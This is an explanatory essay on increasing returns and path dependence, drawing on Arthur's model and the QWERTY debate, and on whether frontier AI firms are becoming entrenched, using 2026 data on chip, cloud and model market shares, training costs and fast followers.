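# Increasing returns and the entrenchment of early leaders in AI

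## What are increasing returns, and when do they lock a market in?

A market has increasing returns when each gain in size or adoption makes the next gain easier. Economists use this to explain why some markets end up with one or two dominant firms, and why a firm that pulled ahead early, sometimes by luck, can stay ahead for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, may be competing in such a market. If so, the few current leaders could keep their lead long after the original reasons for it have gone.

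Most markets in economics textbooks have diminishing returns, so growth raises the leader's costs and leaves room for rivals. Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. Builders use the good sites first and each further site costs more, so hydro power and oil end up sharing the market. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that under increasing returns the market would instead go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". He could not say which firm that would be, and economists made little progress on the problem until the 1980s.

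### How a lead grows and why it holds

Economies of scale are the most familiar source of increasing returns. A steelworks costs about the same to build whether it runs at full or half capacity, so the construction cost per ton falls as it makes more steel.

Learning by doing depends on experience rather than current size. People assemble their second flat-pack wardrobe faster than their first, and a factory that has built ten thousand of something usually builds the next one better or more cheaply than a factory that has built ten.

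A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but worth paying for if it reaches everyone in town. The effect can also work through a third party. When many people own one type of computer, programmers write more software for it, which attracts more buyers.

Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or accumulated work by changing provider. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to redirect their salary and every regular payment. Switching costs help a leader keep its existing customers but don't win it new ones, so they prolong a lead that began for some other reason. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs are so high that a market stays with an early winner even if something better exists.

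### Arthur's model of two technologies

W. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford University, handled Marshall's problem by following buyers one at a time. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no law says which side of the road to drive on. Nobody cares which side they use. Once one side happens to attract more drivers, it becomes safer to join them, and soon everyone drives on that side. An observer could be sure that one side would win but couldn't predict which.

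The *Economic Journal* published the paper in 1989, after four leading journals had rejected it over six years. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each immediately chooses a technology and keeps it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but every buyer also benefits more from a technology that more people have already adopted, because technologies improve with use. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved quickly once designers had experience of them in flight.

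Take a buyer who values A at 8 and B at 10, plus 0.2 for each earlier adopter of either. With n_A adopters of A and n_B of B, this buyer turns to A when

8 + 0.2 n_A > 10 + 0.2 n_B, which is the same as n_A − n_B > 2 / 0.2 = 10.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A to this buyer | Value of B to this buyer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 20 | 15 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 30 | 20 | 14 | 14 | either |
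| 31 | 20 | 14.2 | 14 | A |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 14 | A |

Likewise, buyers who prefer A switch to B once B leads by more than 10. While the lead stays within those limits, all buyers follow their own taste, so each new buyer raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by coin toss. Once A leads by more than 10, both kinds of buyer choose A, so every new buyer adds to the lead and nothing in the model can reverse it.

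Arthur proved that one of the two technologies eventually takes the whole market. Which one depends on the order in which early buyers arrive. If buyers follow their own taste when the two options are equally good for them, a lead of 11 buyers locks the market in, and A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 11)/22. With no lead, that chance is one half. If the first five buyers happen to prefer A, it rises to about 73 per cent, even though neither technology is better or preferred by more people overall. Lock-in takes 121 buyers on average, and buyers who arrive after it have no effect on the outcome.

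The critical lead is the strength of a buyer's preference for one technology over the other, divided by the gain from each earlier adopter, or (b_S − a_S)/s in the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. In a survey of the field, the economic historian Douglas Puffert uses a weaker gain of 0.1 per adopter, so the lead has to exceed 20 (Puffert, in *Path Dependence*). The average wait before lock-in then rises from 121 buyers to 441. Increasing returns therefore have to be strong compared with the differences in what customers want, or rivals can coexist for a long time.

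To lock a market in, increasing returns also have to continue as adoption grows. Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. Suppose the bonus in the example stops growing at 20 adopters. A is then never worth more than 12 to a buyer who prefers B, while B is worth more than 12 to that buyer once it has over ten adopters of its own. From that point A cannot take such buyers away, however large its lead. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether more users, data and computing power keep adding to a leader's advantage or stop adding much beyond a size that several companies can reach.

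In this model, a few extra adopters can change the result before lock-in, but a small government subsidy to the loser does nothing afterward. In the last row of the table, it would take more than 6 per buyer to win back even those who prefer B, and the required sum grows with each new adopter of A. A subsidy large enough to work may tip the whole market to B.

To keep the mathematics simple, Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices or give away samples, and that buyers neither wait nor look ahead. He expected foresight to worsen lock-in on the whole, since people who care about compatibility will buy the technology they expect to win, and so help it win. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) repeats this view. His critics concluded that foresight would instead reduce lock-in.

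### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

In a variant of the model, all buyers have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each further one, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Each buyer in turn chooses A because it is worth more at the time, although B would be better for everyone once more than 30 people had adopted it. Increasing returns can therefore lead a market to the worse technology, as well as making the winner depend on chance.

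Economists wanted to know whether this happens in real markets, and for years their main example was the QWERTY keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Around 1870, Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington put it into production. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with a more sensible layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

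David's explanation starts with touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought the keyboard that available typists knew, and trainees learned the keyboard that offices had. The larger the system grew, the cheaper it became to join. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the machines adapted to the people. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that the system was wrong, he cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. He also warned that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

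Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reported in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's keyboard layout. Their article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), described a Navy experiment in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines increased their speed by 75 per cent, against 28 per cent for 18 typists given further training on QWERTY. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, but the averages of the first four and last four scores for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four scores alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test, Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, was in charge of the Navy experiment.

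Strong's test, for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s, gave a very different result. Ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to type as fast on Dvorak as they once had on QWERTY. When he then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, the QWERTY group improved faster. This sample was also small. Still, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis collected found that Dvorak's advantage was at most two to six per cent, which is too small to expect an industry to retrain its workforce.

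The critics have a much stronger case on the keyboard's quality than on David's account of how QWERTY came to dominate. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's claim about independent typing schools. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did so in the years that mattered. A keyboard that is about as good as its rivals can still owe its position to an early start. The origins of the layout are also disputed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) attributes the layout to creative design and says that earlier writers overlooked the competitive and intellectual-property strategies around it.

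There is some experimental evidence against harmful lock-in. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study in which people chose between competing platforms sixty times and never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start. This suggests that a head start isn't always decisive, but it is weaker evidence about industries where commitments last for years and are expensive to reverse.

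### Three degrees of path dependence

David and Arthur described such markets as path dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The phrase covers claims of very different strength, and Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated them:

- First-degree path dependence is persistence without harm. A person who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
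- Second-degree path dependence is a choice that turns out worse than an alternative, where nobody could have known this at the time. People regret the choice, but it was reasonable when they made it.
- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake. A better outcome was, or still is, within reach, people could have known about it, and the market fails to get there.

In their view, only the third degree is a market failure, and it must be rare. If B is better, its owner can sell below cost to the first buyers and recover the loss from later ones. The market stays stuck only if somebody sees the better option and yet fails to profit from it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, and that less was known about other settings.

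The bar is high partly because they count the cost of switching like any other cost, so if switching would cost more than it gained, staying put is efficient by definition. The remedy they describe also requires an owner who can foresee the better outcome and afford the early losses. Puffert replies that the cases of interest usually involve poor foresight, as one would expect with a new product in an untested market. He adds that path dependence also matters because it decides who wins, which the three degrees leave out. Even when two technologies are equally good for the public, one firm may collect the profits while the other closes.

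Evidence that harmful lock-in is rare doesn't show that leads are short. How long leads last matters more for AI, because a lasting lead could put great wealth and influence in a few hands even if the leaders' models were the best available throughout.

Even with network effects, though, a first mover can quickly lose its lead if a rival offers something customers care about and most of them have yet to choose. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for close to two years. The rival VHS format used a bigger cassette, which held more tape. The VHS machines that RCA started selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours, against two for Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Viewers who swapped tapes or rented films gained from owning the same format as other people, but in 1977 most households had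 not yet bought a recorder.

### Natural monopoly, market power and entrenchment

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for two firms is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the output between them. Water supply is the usual example. Let the pipes cost F and each litre c, so that C(Q) = F + cQ. Two companies serving the same streets would pay 2F between them for the same water. The condition can fail if the cost of each extra unit climbs as a firm grows, and whether frontier AI satisfies it is disputed.

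The condition concerns only cost. Which firm serves the market, and whether it will still be there in ten years, depends on contestability, the degree to which newcomers can enter a market and displace the firms already in it. A water company's pipes are worth nothing anywhere else, so a challenger that fails loses everything it spent on laying them, and few will try. A coach operator risks less because it can move its coaches to another route if the first one fails.

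Debates about AI often conflate concentration, market power and entrenchment, which can occur separately. Concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or set terms without losing its customers. Entrenchment is a lead that lasts because being ahead helps a firm stay ahead.

The only coach operator on a route makes all the sales, but has little market power if another could start running next week. Market power can also exist without concentration, as when dozens of small software suppliers each have customers who would find it painful to leave. A dominant share may not last, as when Myspace lost its lead to Facebook, and AltaVista and Yahoo lost theirs to Google. A drug maker can have market power without being entrenched, charging a high price until its patent expires and then losing most of its sales to copies.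 And a firm may keep its lead for decades through experience and low costs while the threat of entry holds its prices down. Evidence that a few companies lead in AI today therefore doesn't show that they can exploit their customers or that they will still lead later.

### The layers of the AI industry

The answers may also differ between the industry's four layers. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that carry out the calculations. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those used for AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The second layer is data centres, which house chips by the thousand and supply electricity and cooling. The largest owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. The third layer is the models, which come from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The top layer is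 the applications people use, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and AI features in search engines and office software.

Training adjusts a model, through repeated calculation on large amounts of data, until it performs well. Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task.

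This division matters for increasing returns because costs grow differently in each activity. A developer pays for a training run once, however many customers it then serves, so training is a source of economies of scale. Inference uses chips and electricity each time a model runs, so its cost grows with the number of users. Chip makers gain from learning by doing and from the software programmers have written for their chips. At the application layer, habits and stored work can make it hard for users to leave.

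A company may be strong in one layer and dependent in another. Anthropic trains some of the most capable models but rents much of its computing power from Google and Amazon, which both offer competing models. Google, by contrast, is vertically integrated, meaning that it owns several successive stages of production. It designs AI chips, owns data centres, trains models and sells applications.

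## How concentrated is frontier AI today?

In late 2026, chips are the most concentrated layer of the AI industry. Nvidia still makes about nine-tenths of all AI chip sales, while the top AI model usually loses its place within months. Which companies lead in models also depends on whether one counts revenue, users or the amount of text that models process.

### Chips and data centres

In 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Its share of AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI, was still roughly 90 per cent in August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors, had recently more than doubled its quarterly data centre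 revenue to $6.7 billion, with no visible effect on Nvidia's share. Google and other large cloud companies also develop their own chips with help from Broadcom and Marvell. Sales figures can miss chips that a company makes for its own data centres, so the 90 per cent figure may overstate Nvidia's hold on its largest customers.

In China, domestic makers such as Huawei and Cambricon now supply more than half of the AI chips, although Nvidia still leads in training frontier models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Outside China, most of Nvidia's challengers depend on TSMC, as Nvidia does. TSMC makes nearly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to International Business Times, and its customers include AMD, Broadcom and the hyperscalers. A company that designed a better chip than Nvidia's would still have to compete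 with Nvidia for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

The market for cloud computing, or rented computing power, has become slightly less concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 66 per cent of the market in the third quarter of 2023 (*AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate*, 2023). Three years later, Synergy put their combined share at 61 per cent, with Amazon at 26, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16 (Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives the full ranking). Over the same period, the market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. The OECD gives the three largest companies 74 per cent in 2023, but Synergy defines the market differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

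Two frontier developers entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, had 3 per cent of the market, and Anthropic had 2 per cent. Anthropic's arrival does little to reduce the market's dependence on Amazon and Google, because both companies supply it. Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

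### Models

The OECD counted 9 companies developing language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Most of the newcomers can't match the leaders, so the OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, meaning those whose models give the best performance available at their price.

This example uses four imaginary models, priced per million tokens. Developers measure and bill usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words.

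| Model | Quality score | Price | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $10.00 | yes |
| B | 55 | $2.00 | yes |
| C | 50 | $3.00 | no, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | 40 | $0.20 | yes |

Three of the four are on the frontier, but a customer who needs a score of 60 can buy only A. The number of developers on the real frontier rose from two to eight in about three years, so customers have more good offers across the range of quality. But the eight companies may not all compete for the hardest work.

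Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Du (2026) calculates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the index for inference fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is equivalent to going from just over two equal firms to just under five.

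Prices have also fallen. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models dropped by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may still rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens. Lower prices also do not prove that competition is strong, since better chips and software would cut costs even for a monopolist.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that price competition was mostly among companies that host open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, the prices of open-weight models changed in 10.5 per cent of weekly observations, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed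 models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners. Instead of changing prices, developers of closed models tend to release a better model at about the old price.

The leading companies also overtake each other more often than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each had the highest test scores for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic and Google began to overtake OpenAI, but only narrowly and briefly. Use has shifted as quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and the leading model typically kept first place for only a few months. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

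Much of this turnover happens within companies, though. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took users from older versions of Sonnet. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop that discussed this research, adds that new models rarely draw demand from other developers' customers. A list of top models can therefore change completely in a year while the companies that make the models keep most of their business.

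Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public, with Chinese developers of open-weight models some way behind. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 61 points. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came fourth with 57. According to NeuronFeed, this four-point gap was the smallest recorded up to then. Anthropic and Moonshot have both released newer models since. The gap is hard to interpret because, as Demirer and colleagues note, a one-point gain may mean more at one end of such an index than at the other. Public rankings also leave out models that developers offer only to selected customers. The OECD warns that this selective access could favour companies that are already large.

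### Users and revenue

OpenAI has by far the most paying consumers in the United States. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined card payments by 174 million people in *Competition in Generative AI*. In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for a service from at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic, so about five in six of those who paid any of the four were paying OpenAI.

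The two companies are much closer in revenue, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. Consumers supplied about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, but only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's. If the average paying consumer had been worth the same to both, OpenAI's total revenue would have been about

(2.4 / 0.5) × (20 / 60) = 1.6

times Anthropic's, although it had almost five times as many paying consumers. This is a rough estimate, as it applies American customer numbers to worldwide revenue. In Synergy's cloud ranking for the third quarter of 2026, which covers spending by businesses, Anthropic was ahead, with 2 per cent of the market against around 1 per cent for OpenAI.

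At the application layer, the evidence is thinner and mixed. Start-ups are winning most of the new revenue from AI applications, according to a study published in November by CCIA (2026), a technology industry association. The association campaigns on competition policy for its members, so it has an interest in that finding. But visits to AI websites go mainly to a few sites, as MediaPost's *AI Market Is Starting To Look Suspiciously Like Streaming Video* (2026) reports. Both can be true, since a start-up can do well with software for lawyers or programmers without attracting much traffic from the general public.

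### Why market shares are hard to measure

Competition authorities usually begin with market shares. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the legal scholar Stefan Thomas tests four ways of calculating them: revenue, tokens, downloads and web visits. Thomas concludes that no available data covers the whole market on a comparable basis, because people use models in too many different ways.

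Estimates of open-weight models' market share show how large the problem is. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) gives newer figures for OpenRouter. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* covers a similar service run by the software company Vercel, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites estimates by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

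| What is measured | Date | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | under 30% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Tunguz) | June 2026 | 69% |
| Tokens on Vercel's service (Constellation Research) | April 2026 | 11% |
| Tokens on Vercel's service (Constellation Research) | 22 August 2026 | 62% |
| Tokens, Mozilla's estimate (Open Source Initiative) | 2026 | 20% |
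| Revenue, Mozilla's estimate (Open Source Initiative) | 2026 | 4% |

Some of the spread reflects real and rapid growth, and some comes from who the customers are. OpenRouter mainly serves app developers, many of them at young companies, and Constellation Research warns against treating Vercel's service as the whole market. The gap between Mozilla's two figures comes from price. If open-weight models process 20 per cent of tokens for 4 per cent of the revenue, closed models earn six times as much per token. Developers of closed models can lose much of the volume and still keep nearly all of the revenue, which they use to fund their next models.

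Rankings by downloads cover a different set of companies, because nobody can download a closed model. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, also found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their earlier dominance there. But Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that a download is only a request for a file. An automated system that fetches the same model every night can add to the count each time, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people. Web visits, by contrast, capture people who open a chatbot in a browser but miss the requests that businesses'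 software sends directly to a model.

Lawyers normally define a market, calculate each firm's share, and then ask whether any firm has market power. Thomas argues that when the shares can't be calculated, these steps merge into a single analysis of how competition works. He calls for surveys to supply the missing evidence.

Even exact market shares might not be much use. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that shares can shift abruptly in digital markets, where many products are free and customers can easily switch providers or use several at once. Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, add that products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's. Hovenkamp's examples of how vulnerable a dominant firm can be include the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and of xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok is weaker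 evidence for newcomers in general because xAI belongs to a company that ranks sixth in the world in cloud computing, and few newcomers have such a parent.

### What a snapshot cannot show

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), the economist Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission, proposes replacing the single market share with six indicators: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. For AI models, entry and mobility currently look healthy, but access to inputs looks poor because so many developers need chips from the same two companies. Aoki lets the weight of each indicator vary between technologies and over time, which is realistic but leaves much to judgement. For example, access to chips should count heavily if each new generation of models needs far more computing power, but much less if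 small models become good enough for most work.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four possible futures, and nobody yet knows which will happen. They differ in whether models become interchangeable and whether building them stays expensive. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, they end up like medicines whose patents have expired. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, AI resembles the oil business, where customers don't care whose product they buy but only very large companies can supply it. Today's falling prices are compatible with both of these outcomes.

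Frequent changes of leader are also weaker evidence of an open market than they seem, because in Arthur's model competition looks lively until lock-in. Something similar may be happening on OpenRouter, where the number of companies offering closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, even as they overtook one another.

A concentrated market can be more open to competition than it looks. OpenAI's large share of paying consumers protects it only if those customers stay when a rival offers something better or cheaper, and Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat the main AI services as substitutes.

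## Does the cost of building a frontier model keep newcomers out?

A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer pays before the model earns anything. That has kept most companies from leading the field, but several follow a few months behind on much smaller budgets. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether these followers are enough to keep the market open, partly because they disagree about how to count the cost.

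### The argument for natural monopoly

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI may be a natural monopoly, because training is a large fixed cost and each answer costs little. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per thousand queries to run, a company that handles a trillion queries spends $2 per thousand, including training. A rival with an equally expensive model and a tenth of the traffic spends $11 per thousand. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made the argument again in 2024 and described the cost of training as a barrier to entry.

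Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that the same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries as well as many users. They also report that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. If the cost of a competitive model triples each year while the market stays the same size, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

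Skilled people are scarce too, and training more takes years. Researchers prefer employers with other good researchers and enough chips for ambitious work, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

Korinek and Vipra fear that AI will follow the path of earlier digital platforms, where many companies entered and lost money for years, hoping to become the winner. Most ran out of funds, and the survivors began to charge monopoly prices. Still, when they wrote in September 2024, 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They also thought the market might grow fast enough to pay for the rising costs, but left the question open.

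### How large is the fixed cost?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, agree that training is expensive and queries are cheap, but argue that this alone doesn't create a natural monopoly. Their example is a ping-pong ball factory. Once demand exceeds its capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs, and both industries turned out to have room for competitors. The factory comparison fits data centres better than models. A developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can get, so it doesn't have to train the model again to meet growing demand.

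Their better argument is that the fixed cost is small compared with demand. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that serving ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion, against revenue of more than $10 billion. A market of that size would have about $5 billion left after serving costs, enough for five companies to train a $1 billion model each.

The $1 billion understates the cost of competing. It is an outside guess at the cost of one model, and such estimates usually cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for earlier experiments and failed models. The $5 billion is out of date, because it is based on a press report from July 2024, while the revenue is for 2025.

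Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If half of this went to research and training, the fixed cost was about $8 billion. The table also shows the result if the share was only a quarter.

| Billions of dollars | Goldstein and Salib | Half on research | A quarter on research |
|---|---|---|---|
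| Revenue | over 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Serving users | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Left for fixed costs | over 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fixed costs | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Result | over +4 | −3 | −3 |

OpenAI's computing bill exceeded its revenue by $3 billion, before salaries and other expenses, regardless of how it divided the computing between research and other uses. The fixed cost would have been only $1 billion if research had used a sixteenth of the computing.

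Narechania conceded that competition between software companies wastes little, because writing a program costs very little compared with building a power plant and a grid. That argument no longer applies to frontier AI, which costs one company $8 billion a year.

A loss doesn't prove that only one firm can survive, though. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses mainly to investment in research and growth, and much of what OpenAI spent in 2025 was for models it would sell later, in a larger market. But so far its costs have grown as fast as that market. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year, to $10 billion, and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion.

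Anthropic shows that a company can compete at the frontier without the largest budget. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and came to roughly $6.5 billion in 2025. Its models have since led the rankings. A place at the frontier therefore cost several billion dollars a year, which more than one company can afford but very few new ones can.

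### How much does a follower save?

Most of Goldstein and Salib's case rests on fast followers, developers that match the best models some months later and at lower cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months, as researchers find more efficient methods. If the leader paid C₀, a follower that waits t months pays

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

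A model that cost $1 billion to build would cost $500 million eight months later and $125 million after two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway age in which the price of laying track halved every eight months. The first company would have had little time to enjoy its monopoly before a competitor built a line for much less.

The formula puts the cost of matching the frontier after six months at $595 million, a saving of only about 40 per cent. Goldstein and Salib say that matching it is cheap by then. For that to be true, the rest of the saving has to come from another source, such as copying the leader's methods.

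The cost of following also rises with the cost of leading. A company that stays one year behind pays about 35 per cent of what the leader paid, which was $35 million when the best model cost $100 million and is $354 million when the best model costs $1 billion. Following can therefore become too expensive for most start-ups and universities, even if it remains cheap compared with leading.

Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that capability grows as a power law of the computing used in training, so each doubling of capability requires multiplying the computing by the same large factor. If capability were proportional to computing raised to the power 0.1, for example, doubling it would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computing, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would still reach 79 per cent of its capability. That may be plenty for a customer who wants emails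 summarised, but useless for one with a programming task that only the best model can finish.

### What DeepSeek's $5 million paid for

DeepSeek is the standard example of a cheap follower. It reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, which was released in December 2024 and was much better than GPT-4. OpenAI had spent over $100 million on GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. At the trend rate of halving every eight months, that cost would have fallen to about $16 million, so DeepSeek's reported cost was well below the trend. V3 was also close to the best models of its own time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four tests into one score, and V3 got 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o.

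Critics object that the $5 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 leaves out the cost of the research DeepSeek needed to learn how to train it so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but reply that OpenAI's published figure also leaves out research costs. They add that now the research exists, anyone can build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million.

The comparison with GPT-4 can hold despite the objection, but entering the market would cost more than $5 million. A newcomer would have to hire people able to carry out the training and would probably need to run some experiments of its own, even with DeepSeek's published methods to follow. The resulting model would only match one from 2024. To compete in late 2026, the newcomer would have to match much newer models, which would require unpublished research or a large budget, and probably both.

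### How far behind are the followers now?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to track because the date anyone could first download them is public. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of its weights and the first day a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

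The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. None had appeared in the month since K3.1 Pro's release, so by 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average lag at four months for the period from January to the end of May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a lag of 6 to 18 months over the whole history of open models, and notes that the gap has stayed stable even though open developers have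 far smaller budgets.

All of these figures compare publicly available models. They probably understate a leading developer's technical lead because, as Raschka points out, the developer may have been running a better model internally for months. Public models matter more for competition over customers.

### Distillation

Some followers save money through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to give similar answers. They pay for the queries and the training, but avoid much of the trial and error that went into producing good answers. Because distillation requires access to a stronger model, it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

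It also gives the leaders some control over their followers. They can close accounts that appear to be harvesting answers, or offer their best models only to customers they trust. A follower cut off from those models would have to do more of its own research, and its costs might no longer halve every eight months.

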